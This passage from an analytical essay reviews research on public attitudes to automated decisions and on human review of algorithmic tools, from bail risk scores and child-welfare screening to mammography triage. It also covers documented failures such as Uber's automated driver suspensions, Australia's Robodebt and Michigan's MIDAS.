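A workshop study of sixty people can't show how common these views are. *Who is the fairest of them all?* (Helberger, Araujo and de Vreese, 2020) asked a representative sample of 958 Dutch adults whether a human or an AI system would make the fairer decision, and 38% chose AI while 23% chose a human. The paper's statement that most respondents thought AI fairer is true only if the 30% who gave no clear answer are excluded, which raises AI's share to 54%.

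A quarter of the respondents mentioned emotions, some in favour of AI and others in favour of humans. Of the 585 people who clearly chose either humans or AI, 22% thought AI fairer because it has no feelings, and 9% thought humans fairer because they do. One respondent said that an AI system can fine a driver for running a red light, while a person can consider whether there was a medical emergency. An American in Woodruff and colleagues' workshops had used the same offence as an example of a decision that needs no explanation.

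The Dutch question didn't specify a decision, so respondents may have had very different ones in mind. A German survey from July 2021 asked people to rate particular cases and explain their ratings. Szafran and Bach (2024), in *The Human Must Remain the Central Focus*, sorted the 3,697 written answers by the reasons people gave, and could interpret 3,404 of them. An answer could contain several reasons.

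| Reason | Number of answers |
|---|---|
| Every person is unique, so comparing people is wrong | 745 |
| Data capture only part of a person's life | 600 |
| Only people have the skills to decide about people | 513 |
| AI is useful as an aid if people stay in control | 404 |
| The decision should involve a conversation | 388 |
| AI is objective | 169 |
| Human deciders may be prejudiced | 96 |
| People may adopt AI recommendations without question | 32 |
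| Nobody can fully understand how the AI decides | 25 |

Many of these answers are about mistakes in the individual case rather than a lack of humanity. An office could address some of these concerns by collecting better information. A conversation lets an applicant explain why she fell behind on an earlier loan, and it also shows her that somebody has listened. Other respondents wanted a human to decide because a person can be held to account.

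Few people mentioned the danger of rubber-stamping, but those who did understood it well. One wrote that employees adopt a program's recommendations "without criticism due to time pressure".

### Jobs, prisons, benefits and banks

The written answers came from a survey experiment. *Humans versus machines* (Kern, Gerdon and colleagues, 2022) analysed its fairness ratings from 3,930 people. Each participant read four short scenarios, one each about a bank, an employer, a prison and an employment agency. A computer program either made the decision, gave a recommendation to an employee who made the final decision, or only supplied information for the employee to assess. The researchers also varied whether the program used information from the internet and whether the decision would help or penalise somebody. For the prison they asked only about early release, because they considered a punitive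 version too problematic to show people.

On average, participants thought decisions by the program alone were the least fair, and they rated a recommendation followed by a human decision about as fair as a mainly human decision. Across all the scenarios, though, they chose "a little fair" or "not at all fair" more often than the two higher ratings, which suggests some scepticism about any decision made with a computer's help. They objected to full automation most strongly for jobs and prison and least for banks, with employment agencies in between. For jobs and unemployment, they thought decisions that helped people were fairer than decisions that penalised them.

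The scenarios described an employee making the final decision, but didn't specify how long she had or whether she ever disagreed with the program, so participants could imagine a careful reviewer. Their ratings therefore support requiring final approval from a person who reviews cases carefully, but don't show what they would think of an official who signs forty orders an hour.

### Empathy, consistency and the fear of being overlooked

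In 2018 the psychologists Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray published experiments linking people's aversion to machines making moral decisions with the perception that machines lack a mind. Some such studies measure how much mind people attribute to a machine after they have read about it, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. In *Heartless Rulez! Mechanical objectivity, empathic understanding, and the permissibility of AI*, Schenk (2025) instead told 793 Swiss university students what the machine could do.

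In Schenk's scenarios, an AI system decides by itself whether to convict somebody of an assault that caused minor injuries. The scenarios vary in whether the system always reaches the same decision when the events are the same, and in whether it can empathise with the accused and the victim and lets this influence its decision. Students rated on a five-point scale how permissible it was to let the system decide. Consistency raised the ratings by 0.26 points and empathy by 0.45. Empathy mattered nearly twice as much to students who placed a high value on relationships and helping others as to those who placed a low value on them.

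If the students had wanted a human judge only because the judge was human, giving the machine empathy should have made little difference. But the scenario simply stated that the machine had empathy. As Schenk notes, researchers widely agree that AI has so far shown no sign of feelings, although it can imitate them. The experiment didn't test whether imitated empathy would satisfy anyone. It wouldn't satisfy Susienka, who thinks a person must bear the moral weight of a grave decision.

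Consistency and empathy conflict less than they seem to. A benefits office could be both lenient and consistent by excusing every claimant who reports a job late because of a death in the family. But consistency does rule out leniency that depends on which employee answers the phone, and some of the Americans in the workshops wanted to keep that kind of leniency.

The German complaint that every person is unique has a counterpart in medicine. Grange's *Algorithmically Controlled Automated Decision-Making and Societal Acceptability* summarises a 2019 study by Longoni and colleagues, who found that patients were more reluctant to use health care from AI than from a human. Part of the reason was "uniqueness neglect", the worry that a machine will overlook what is different about their case. That worry can be mistaken, because a program that reads a patient's whole record may consider more of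 her circumstances than a doctor who has time for only one page.

### When people prefer the machine

In other experiments, people viewed AI more favourably than a human, particularly when they lost. *For Me or Against Me?* (Choi and Chao, 2024) reports six experiments with 2,794 participants. In one, students imagined that they were interns in a dispute over who deserved credit for a project. Either a human resources manager with ten years' experience or an AI system trained on ten years of personnel data settled the dispute. Students who won thought the manager and the AI about equally fair, but those who lost rated the AI 0.72 points fairer on a seven-point scale.

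But losing affected the fairness ratings more than whether a manager or an AI decided. Students who lost rated the manager 1.84 points lower than students who won did. Choi and Chao suggest that winners have no reason to examine how the decision was made, while losers look for bias and expect less of it from an unemotional machine. Participants were also more willing to accept an unfavourable decision if they thought the decision-maker was fair. AI's advantage shrank when the researchers reminded people that it can be biased.

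The interns had less reason than most people to fear that the AI would overlook them, because in the scenario it would consider their past behaviour at work. Szafran and Bach describe a simulated job application that gave a different result. In it, 282 North Americans applied for a paid online task, and either a person or an AI system accepted or rejected them. Overall, the applicants favoured the human decision-maker.

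People can change their minds about a system when they learn more about it or see what it does. Choi and Chao cite research in which people who expected discrimination preferred to be judged by an algorithm, until they learned that it had been trained on earlier human judgements. Helberger and colleagues describe research on algorithm aversion, in which people stopped wanting to use a program after seeing it make mistakes. *Teacher or Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of school pupils, describes research on essay marking in which students couldn't reliably tell who had marked their work, but lost confidence in the marks when they learned that AI had given them.

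### Have attitudes moved?

Most of these findings are old by the standards of AI. Woodruff and colleagues held their workshops in late 2019, and the German survey took place more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Schenk's paper appeared in 2025, but the students answered between 2021 and 2023. *Humans vs. AI* (Araujo, Brosius and colleagues, 2023) reports a July 2019 survey of 6,643 people in ten European countries, mostly about AI in news and social media. People who trusted public institutions more were more positive about AI that recommends news or moderates users' posts.

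Choi and Chao cite a later poll, from 2023, in which 50% of 17,000 people were comfortable with organisations using AI to inform decisions and only 22% were uncomfortable. This more favourable result doesn't show that attitudes have changed since the German survey, because the poll asked how comfortable people were with AI in general, while the German survey asked how fair particular decisions were. To find out whether attitudes have changed by 2026, researchers would have to put the German scenarios to a new, comparable sample.

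Participants in 2019 pictured software that applied fixed criteria and could not discuss them. A current language model can ask a claimant why she reported her job late and take her answer into account, so people who wanted a caseworker because software was rigid may now care less about having one. That wouldn't apply to people who want somebody to answer for the decision or another human being to understand what it means for them.

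### Where people most want a person

Only Kern and colleagues compared several of these decisions in one experiment, so any ranking beyond their four settings is partly guesswork. Medicine is the hardest to place in a ranking. Szafran and Bach describe a survey by Formosa and colleagues of 478 North Americans, who thought humans more appropriate than an algorithm for diagnosing disease and for allocating resources such as transplant organs. But participants in the workshops often wanted whichever system diagnosed strokes most accurately.

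| Decision | How strongly people want a person | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early release from prison; hiring and dismissal | Very strongly | Kern and colleagues |
| Diagnosis and allocation of treatment | Strongly, though accuracy may come first in an emergency | Szafran and Bach; Woodruff and colleagues |
| Support for unemployed people | Moderately | Kern and colleagues |
| Loans and other bank products | Less strongly | Kern and colleagues |
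| Parking fines; whether an athlete was over a line | Hardly at all | Woodruff and colleagues |

Stakes don't fully explain this order. A missed stroke is usually worse than a lost job offer, yet people seem more willing to rely on a machine to detect a stroke than to choose whom to hire. People may be especially unwilling to let software judge what somebody is like and how they will behave, as employers and prison authorities do. Kern and colleagues similarly suggest that banking and unemployment decisions may seem easier to standardise than hiring or release from prison.

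### Preferences as reasons for policy

Helberger and colleagues don't think citizens should be the final judges of how institutions use automated decisions, because misconceptions about technology often cloud their views. That is a good reason to examine why people prefer a human. Someone may want a caseworker because she believes that software can't take a death in the family into account. The office can test that belief. If it is false, her preference is a reason to explain the software better, but not much reason to hire a caseworker.

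Another claimant may know that the software is just as accurate and still want to tell her story to a person. No test can show that she is wrong to want this. Huq may be right that the next generation won't share this wish, but an office that serves people today should give it some weight. In the review rule, this wish is part of *v*, the value of human participation apart from any effect on mistakes.

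We can learn little from these studies about how large *v* should be. The German scenarios gave no error rates, so participants could ask for a human decision without giving anything up. Workshop participants were asked to weigh accuracy, but mostly against explanations and appeals. Researchers could learn more by telling respondents, for example, that software wrongly stops payments to 10 in 100 flagged claimants and a caseworker to 12, then asking which they would choose. They should ask before respondents know how their own case turned out, because Choi and Chao found that winning or losing strongly affects what seems fair.

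Some preferences should not count. A borrower may like a bank manager who does favours for families he knows, but the bank has no duty to preserve that advantage at other applicants' expense.

Acceptance is a poor goal in itself, although institutions have practical reasons to want it. Suppose a mother's payments stop because somebody else's wages were mistakenly counted as hers, and she accepts the decision because she thinks a computer has no grudge against her. She doesn't complain, so the office doesn't correct the mistake. An office could also gain acceptance by telling claimants that an employee makes every final decision, even if she approves whatever the software proposes. To learn whether claimants would accept how decisions are really made, the office would have to tell them how long the employee spends on each case and how often she changes the result.

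Averages also hide people who want the opposite of what the majority wants. A job applicant who expects prejudice from a recruiter may feel safer with software, and a rule requiring human decisions for everyone would take that choice away from her. A right to opt out of a machine's decision would serve both her and the applicant who wants to be interviewed. This right suits loans and benefits better than criminal trials, where the public also has an interest in how courts reach their verdicts.

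## Studies of human participation in systems already in use

Field studies observe reviewers at work, where they have information and face pressures that laboratory experiments leave out. But researchers can rarely control what these reviewers see, and they often learn only part of what happened afterwards.

### A fault that showed screeners the wrong score

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, screeners at the child-welfare hotline decide whether a report of abuse or neglect should lead to an investigation. Since August 2016, software has given most reports a score from 1 to 20. One model predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home, and another predicts whether somebody will report the child again. The screener sees the highest score that any child in the case receives from either model. A score of 18 or more from the removal model makes the case a "mandatory screen-in",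 but the screener can still decline to investigate if a supervisor approves.

Some time after the launch, the county discovered that some database queries had been wrongly returning zeros. A family with a long history of contact with the authorities might have looked as if it had none. Showing screeners false scores on purpose would be unethical, but De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) could use the accident in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Using data on 11,802 reports, they recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones screeners had been shown.

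Screeners investigated 66% of the cases that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. When the screen showed a score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the cases whose correct score was higher and around 30% of the others. The social workers who visited the families accepted more than half of the first group for services and 15% of the second.

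The screeners had heard the caller's account, which the model had not used. They could also open the county's records, which still showed the history that the software had counted as zero. They had learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read those records without a score. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these conditions probably helped, but they couldn't test them separately, and they ask whether screeners hired after the launch would do as well. The tool also didn't explain its scores. A list of the inputs might have exposed the fault, or it might have persuaded screeners that they didn't need to open the records.

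The study's "correct" score is what the model would have calculated from the right inputs, not the child's true risk. The results therefore show that screeners partly made up for faulty scores, but not that they would improve on a working model. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the correct ones. Screeners still investigated more than half of the cases wrongly labeled mandatory, though some of these may have warranted investigation, since a family with a correct score of 17 is not low-risk.

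### Bail judges who overrule the tool

American bail judges decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 of these judges and 37,855 cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime. The city's tool adds up points for factors such as age, criminal record and charges, then recommends release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations. They detained 12% of the defendants the tool recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended detaining.

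Judges are hard to compare with the tool because nobody finds out what a detained defendant would have done if released. If a judge releases only the people she trusts, they will probably behave better than the people she detained would have, so their behavior is a poor guide to what would happen if the tool released some of the detained defendants. When Angelova and colleagues made no assumptions about the detained defendants, their data were consistent with anywhere from 0% to 98% of the judges doing worse than the tool.

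They got around this by using the court's rota. Which judge hears a case depends largely on who is on duty, so different judges get similar defendants. Suppose that, among defendants with low risk scores, judges who release 80% see misconduct in 12% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it in 14%. Extending this trend suggests a misconduct rate of 16% if everyone in that group were released, as they would be if the tool decided alone.

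The researchers repeated this for many score cut-offs and then compared each judge with the tool at her own release rate. For example, they would compare a judge who releases 85% of her defendants with a tool that releases the 85% with the lowest scores. This way, a judge's leniency doesn't affect the comparison, which depends only on whom she chooses to release.

On average, the judges' discretion led to 24 more cases of misconduct per 1,000 released defendants than following the tool would have. About 90% of the judges did worse than the tool, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

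The better judges overrode the tool about as often as the worse ones, and the defendants for whom the two groups overrode it looked similar on the factors it used. The judges seem to have differed in how they used other information. In a survey, the better judges gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

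A court that wanted to let only the best judges override the tool would struggle to identify them. The estimates for individual judges are too imprecise, and the better judges were similar to the others in experience, demographics and politics, although fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The study also provides little evidence about judges who listen to defendants, because the judges in it usually made up their minds from a written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing.

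### Giving judges the score at random

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of another tool, the Public Safety Assessment, which calculates risk from a defendant's age and criminal history. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court commissioners, who act as judges at the first hearing, received its scores and recommendation in a random half of cases. The final results, in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024), show that the commissioners' decisions moved modestly towards the recommendations. For example, among defendants who scored 5 out of 6 for the risk of a new crime, the tool reduced the share released without having to pay bail from 58% to 45%.

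Even so, defendants' outcomes were similar with and without the tool. In the group with the tool, 28% were linked to new criminal activity, compared with 27% in the group without it. The groups also did not differ significantly in violent crime, missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

The researchers' best guess is that the scores didn't separate risky defendants from safe ones very well, and that bail rarely affected behaviour. They estimate that only about 5% of defendants would behave differently depending on the commissioner's decision. If that is right, even a perfect tool or judge could have prevented little misconduct through bail, though either could still have spared people an unnecessary demand for money.

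*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) uses interim data from the same trial, covering 1,891 cases, to measure these unnecessary demands for bail as well. Randomisation solves part of the problem of unseen outcomes. Suppose that, out of 1,000 defendants in each group, judges without the tool release 680 without bail, of whom 550 behave well, and judges with the tool release 700, of whom 560 behave well. Both groups should contain about the same number of people who would behave well if released, so the judges with the tool have made about ten fewer unnecessary demands, though nobody knows the total. They have also released ten more people who offended, so the overall number of mistakes is about the same.

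In the real data, too, the tool had no significant effect on the judges' error rate. The tool alone would have made more mistakes than the judges, mainly by requiring bail from people who would have behaved well without it. But the researchers could only estimate a range for its performance, because no defendant in the trial had a decision made by the tool alone. A large language model tested as a replacement for the judge also did worse than the judges.

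This seems to contradict the result from the mid-Atlantic city, where the tool did better than most judges. But Angelova and colleagues compared the judge and the tool at the same release rate, while Ben-Michael and colleagues took the Wisconsin recommendations as they stood, which were stricter than the judges. A tool can rank defendants well and still have its cut-off in the wrong place. The city had also developed its own tool and tested it on local defendants, while the Public Safety Assessment uses the same scoring everywhere and seems to have predicted poorly in Dane County.

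In a second randomised trial, in Utah, the judges were stricter than the tool. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) analysed 9,855 cases from the trial. Utah judges make the first bail decision from written files, without hearing from the defendant or a lawyer. Without the tool, they set cash bail against what it would have recommended in 52.7% of all cases, compared with 46.1% when they had the tool.

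Whether the tool improved decisions in Utah depends on how harmful unnecessary bail is. The more weight Imai and colleagues gave to the harm of cash bail, the more the comparison favoured giving judges the tool, while other weights often left the answer unclear. They also point out that a risk score predicts only what a defendant would do if released. A judge deciding whether bail is worth imposing also needs to know whether it would prevent an offence, fail to prevent one, or cause one, perhaps because the defendant lost a job.

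*Man and Machine* (2026), a review of AI tools in judicial decisions, concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing. Most of the tools are simple points systems, so the studies show more about how judges treat advice than about how good current AI's advice could be.

### What an override rate measures

A regulator who suspects rubber-stamping might ask how often reviewers disagree with the software. That rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often they would have disagreed without seeing its output. Three of these studies allow a comparison of the two rates.

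| Setting | Disagreement without the tool | Disagreement with it |
|---|---|---|
| Bail, Dane County | 30% | 25% |
| Bail, Utah | 58% | 52% |
| Child-welfare reports that met the mandatory level | 42% | 29% |

The bail figures come from random assignment. The child-welfare figures compare cases before and after the launch. They use the corrected scores, so some of these cases didn't carry the label they should have after the launch.

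In Dane County, judges who saw the recommendation made decisions that matched it in about 75% of cases, but about 70% would have matched even if they had not seen it. An agreement rate of 95% at the benefits office could mean that caseworkers click "approve" without looking, or that they would reach the same answers as the software on their own. The office could find out which by hiding the fraud score from caseworkers in a random sample of cases.

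Reviewers may also follow a recommendation because it changes the consequences of a decision for them. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommending leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in marginal cases, apart from any effect of the prediction behind the recommendation. Albright attributes this to the changed consequences for judges. For instance, a judge who releases somebody on the tool's advice has an excuse if that person commits a crime.

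Public pressure can have a similar effect. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) found that judges facing re-election were much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and misconduct by defendants hardly changed. Being answerable to the public may therefore make reviewers more cautious but no more accurate.

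### One radiologist or two

The best-tested example of matching human effort to risk comes from breast cancer screening. Swedish clinics normally have two radiologists read every mammogram. In the MASAI trial, which randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, half the women had this standard reading. For the other half, software rated each scan's cancer risk from 1 to 10. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, scans scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist and scans scored 10 went to two. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

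The main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening result and before the next round. Radiologists missed some of these cancers at screening, and others grew later. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results on accuracy. The table also includes the number of cancers found at screening, from EMJ's *AI Boosts Cancer Detection in Swedish Mammography Trial*, and the interval cancers and workload, from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

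| Result | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Radiologists' reading workload | 44% lower | – |

The 12% drop in interval cancers could be due to chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer to 18% more. But the trial did rule out an increase of 20% or more, which was its aim. Radiologists could therefore do much less reading without a large rise in interval cancers. They also found more cancers at screening without more false alarms.

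The benefit of finding the extra cancers is harder to judge. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have been noticed before the next screening round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. Kristina Lång, who led the study, told The ASCO Post that further research on later screening rounds would help show the long-term benefits and risks.

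MASAI supports using a second radiologist only for high-risk scans, but it doesn't show what the first radiologist adds, because no group of women had their scans read by the software alone. It also introduced the sorting and the marks together. A single radiologist might have missed more cancers without the marks, so a clinic that copied only the sorting might not get the same result.

If the benefits office copied this design by assigning two caseworkers to each claim with a high fraud score and one to each of the rest, it would still need to check that one is enough. MASAI could test this because the clinics followed the women for two years, and a missed cancer is usually found eventually. A claimant whose payments are stopped by mistake may give up, so the office may never discover the error.

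### Reviewers who lose practice

A reviewer's error rate, *h* in the review rule, may rise if she comes to rely on the machine. A Polish study of colonoscopy, published in 2025, is one of the few that measured this in practice. Doctors use colonoscopy to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can highlight them on the screen. According to The Decoder, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four centres and included only procedures they did without AI, before and after AI became part of their routine.

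The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before they started using AI. After they started using it, they found at least one in 22.4% of 648 patients whose procedures were done without AI. HMP Global Learning Network reports a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for differences such as the patients' age and sex.

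If the software caused the whole fall, doctors would miss adenomas in about 60 more of every 1,000 patients they examined without it. But the study was observational, so the later patients may have been healthier in ways the adjustment did not account for, or the doctors may have been busier. The study also covered only one AI system.

Still, it complicates the case for keeping a person as a backup. A hospital that relies on doctors to take over when the software fails would need to have them do some procedures without the software and keep measuring their performance. Similarly, a caseworker would need to review a few files each week without a fraud score. The Allegheny screeners had learned their job without a score, so they may have been most effective as a safeguard in the first years after the launch.

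### What offices don't record

Unseen outcomes are a problem in many decisions besides bail. At the Allegheny hotline, social workers visited only the families screeners chose to investigate, so the study couldn't measure how many children needed help in the cases screeners turned away. Similarly, a benefits office that never rechecks a sample of the claims it refuses can't tell whether a reviewer is careful or harsh.

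Averages over reviewers can also mislead. The average judge in the mid-Atlantic city made the tool's decisions worse, but a study of only the best six judges would have found that they improved the decisions. An office that tests human review with a few keen volunteers may learn little about the rest of its staff.

Often there are no public data to study. Palmiotto's research on migration and asylum found that people usually learn about automated systems only after something has gone wrong. The public didn't know about Britain's visa streaming tool until campaigners challenged it in 2020. The Home Office dropped the tool before the case reached court, and Palmiotto notes that its full details remain unknown. Without records of what officers saw and decided, outsiders can't estimate how often officers disagreed with the tool or whether they were right to.

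De-Arteaga and colleagues say that faults like the one in Allegheny are common but rarely admitted. Even in Allegheny, the researchers couldn't reconstruct what the faulty software would have shown for cases from before the launch. To make review testable, an office would have to store the recommendation as it appeared on the screen, the reviewer's decision, her reasons, the time she took and what happened afterwards to the person concerned. It would need these records for approvals as well as overrides, because an office that asks for reasons only when caseworkers disagree with the software can't learn why they let its mistakes through.

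### When discretion helped

People who have more information than a machine can still make worse decisions when they overrule it. Angelova and colleagues describe research by Hoffman, Kahn and Li on managers who could overrule a hiring recommendation. Those who did so often ended up with worse employees, although they presumably knew things about the applicants that the software didn't. Angelova and colleagues also cite a study of doctors treating atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, which found that measurable differences between patients didn't justify most departures from the guidelines.

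The more successful reviewers had information relevant to the outcome and knew how to use it. The Allegheny screeners had the family's real history and years of practice in reading it. The better bail judges considered addiction, mental illness and money, and ordered treatment or counselling more often than the worse judges, who relied more on cash bail. An office can supply the information fairly easily. Teaching people which parts of it to ignore is harder, because a judge who has just seen a released defendant arrested for a violent crime will feel that she has learned something about the next defendant.

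It also helps if a person can check the machine's output against other evidence. For example, a reviewer can see that the software shows no family history when the county's records contain several pages of it. A bail judge cannot make a similar check, because no document shows whether a defendant will turn up for trial. At the benefits office, a call to the employer would reveal the mistaken wage record. Judging whether the claimant had a good excuse for reporting a job late is different, and none of these studies tested reviewers on that kind of question.

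How well people catch errors also depends on the direction of the error. The Allegheny screeners were good at catching scores that were too low, but showed no such clear pattern with scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale. De-Arteaga and colleagues mention a study of Maryland judges who received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow mistakenly lenient ones for violent offences. A fraud reviewer's main job is to catch scores that are too high, so an office shouldn't assume that she will catch them as well as the screeners caught low ones.

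## Documented failures where the person was missing or had no real say

The Allegheny screeners caught many of the scores that were too low because they looked at each report and could open the family's records. Uber's software blocked drivers' accounts without any such review, and in August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined the company 824,990,000 euros for it.

### Drivers blocked by software

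The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation, took a complaint from 171 French drivers to CNIL, the French data protection regulator. The Dutch authority led the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in the Netherlands.

According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers between 2018 and 2022 for suspected fraud or low customer ratings. It permanently removed drivers whose ratings stayed low. *Automated decisions* (2026), from the French regulator CNIL, describes a "complete absence of human intervention". The Dutch authority found that this broke the GDPR's restriction on solely automated decisions, and that Uber hadn't told drivers enough about how it made these decisions.

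Uber disputes some of this. As Sterling reported in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Uber says it never automated permanent removals and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. It also calls the fine disproportionate, because only 126 drivers in Europe lost their accounts over low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes drivers the software suspended for suspected fraud, and the authority has not published a total, according to Rijo (2026), in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. In ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, Uber adds that it dropped the policies years ago and now has human reviews and appeals. Uber has appealed the fine, and no court had made a final decision as of early October 2026.

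The software flagged unnecessary detours as one sign of possible fraud. But a driver may take a longer route to avoid a closed road, or because the passenger asked to stop at a shop. A reviewer with the trip record and the driver's phone number could often find out the reason in a few minutes. Checking before the suspension would save honest drivers from losing income, though a dishonest driver could keep working for perhaps another day. Human review of suspected fraud would probably have prevented some of the harm.

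Human review would have done less for drivers with low ratings. A reviewer who sees only that a driver's average has fallen below the limit can only confirm it. Somebody at Uber had to examine the rule itself before the software ran, including whether the limit was in the right place and whether passengers mark some drivers down out of prejudice. This part of the system didn't need AI, since any program can compare an average with a limit. The fraud detection may have been more sophisticated, but the legal restriction applies either way.

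### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt scheme compared the income that people on benefits had reported with their tax records, and demanded money back from those who seemed to have been overpaid. The scheme was simple automation, which the Royal Commission that investigated it described as "a system of business rules", as quoted in iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

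Before Robodebt, staff did this work fairly carefully. According to the commission's overview, reproduced in the law blog post *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023), officers checked about 20,000 files a year, choosing those with the largest discrepancies and the strongest signs of overpayment. An officer read the file and contacted the person. If that didn't settle the matter, the officer asked the employer what it had paid and when. Under Robodebt, the government planned to pursue about 867,000 possible overpayments, and its predicted savings depended on keeping staff out of most of them. By the end of 2016, the department was sending 20,000 notices a week.

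The software also had to convert a year's income into fortnightly amounts, because benefits depended on fortnightly earnings, and it did this by dividing the total evenly. Suppose a woman earns 2,000 Australian dollars a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting that she earns nothing. Spread over 26 fortnights, her 26,000 dollars make it look as if she earned 1,000 dollars in each fortnight she reported zero. Unless she could prove otherwise, the software would raise a debt.

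Proving otherwise was hard. The notices concerned income from up to five years earlier, while the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Officials left the compliance division's phone number out of the letters to push people online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact. Some who logged on confirmed their annual income without any warning that the software would average it. By late January 2017, 76% of people who had gone through the online system had debts based on averaging, and the debt notices didn't explain the calculation.

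Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, put the unlawful debts at at least 1.763 billion Australian dollars, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government recovered about 751 million from some 381,000 of them. It later cancelled or refunded the debts, and in June 2026 the judge approved a further 475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the first payments were due between October 2026 and March 2027. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts, and the settlement includes people who became mentally ill after such a death.

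An officer following the old procedure would have prevented most of the false debts by looking for the real fortnightly figures. Adding an officer to the new procedure would have achieved much less. In 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff handled the cases but still relied on the tax data to raise a debt if nobody replied, so even attentive staff could have produced false debts.

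Several people further from the individual cases were able to object to the rule. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might be inconsistent with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet the next year didn't mention averaging. Members of the tribunal that heard appeals rejected averaging in many cases, but the department kept using it for everyone else. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated the system and concluded that it complied with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman during that investigation and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal, and it cleared four other people.

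The tribunal had the facts but could correct only the case in front of it, while the Ombudsman examined the whole scheme without having all the facts. Huq worries that correcting cases one at a time leaves a bad system in place. That happened with Robodebt, though the audit he would prefer also failed here. The government gave up averaging only after its Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the process were unlawful.

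The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme called the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm, according to IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*. In its two recommendations on automated decisions, the Royal Commission (2023) asked for a clear way to seek review, explanations in plain language, business rules that outside experts can inspect, and a body to audit automated decisions. Neither recommendation would require a person to decide every case.

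### Michigan, with and without an investigator

Michigan's MIDAS system, which accused people of unemployment fraud, made much the same mistake as Robodebt. Employers reported wages by the quarter, and the agency spread them evenly over the weeks, so someone who worked for one month and claimed benefits for the next two could seem to have hidden wages. Like Robodebt, MIDAS appears to have been ordinary rule-based automation.

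Unlike Robodebt, it allows a rough comparison between a program alone and a program with a person. Between October 2013 and August 2015, the program decided some fraud cases itself and referred others to an investigator. The state later went back over 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. As the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports, it reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the program had made alone, and 44% of the 22,589 in which an investigator had taken part. (The better-known figure of 93% comes from an earlier review of only some of the cases, described in Michigan Public's *State review* (2016).)

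The two groups of cases may have differed, so it is more useful to ask why the investigators were still wrong so often. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gives the reasons for the first 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases with some staff involvement:

| Reason for the reversal | Share of reversals |
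|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a whole quarter | 72% |
| The agency reached the claimant and learned something new | 15% |
| Information had arrived after the decision | 7.5% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% |
| A hearing office sent the case back | 0.5% |

Excluding the cases that the agency reversed because of averaging, about 20% of findings were wrong, compared with 47.5% of all findings. A bad rule therefore caused more of the errors than careless reviewing did. The US Department of Labor later told the agency to stop averaging wages this way. But more than a fifth of the reversals came from talking to the claimant or reading information that arrived late, and a reviewer who could phone claimants and wait a few more weeks might have got those cases right the first time.

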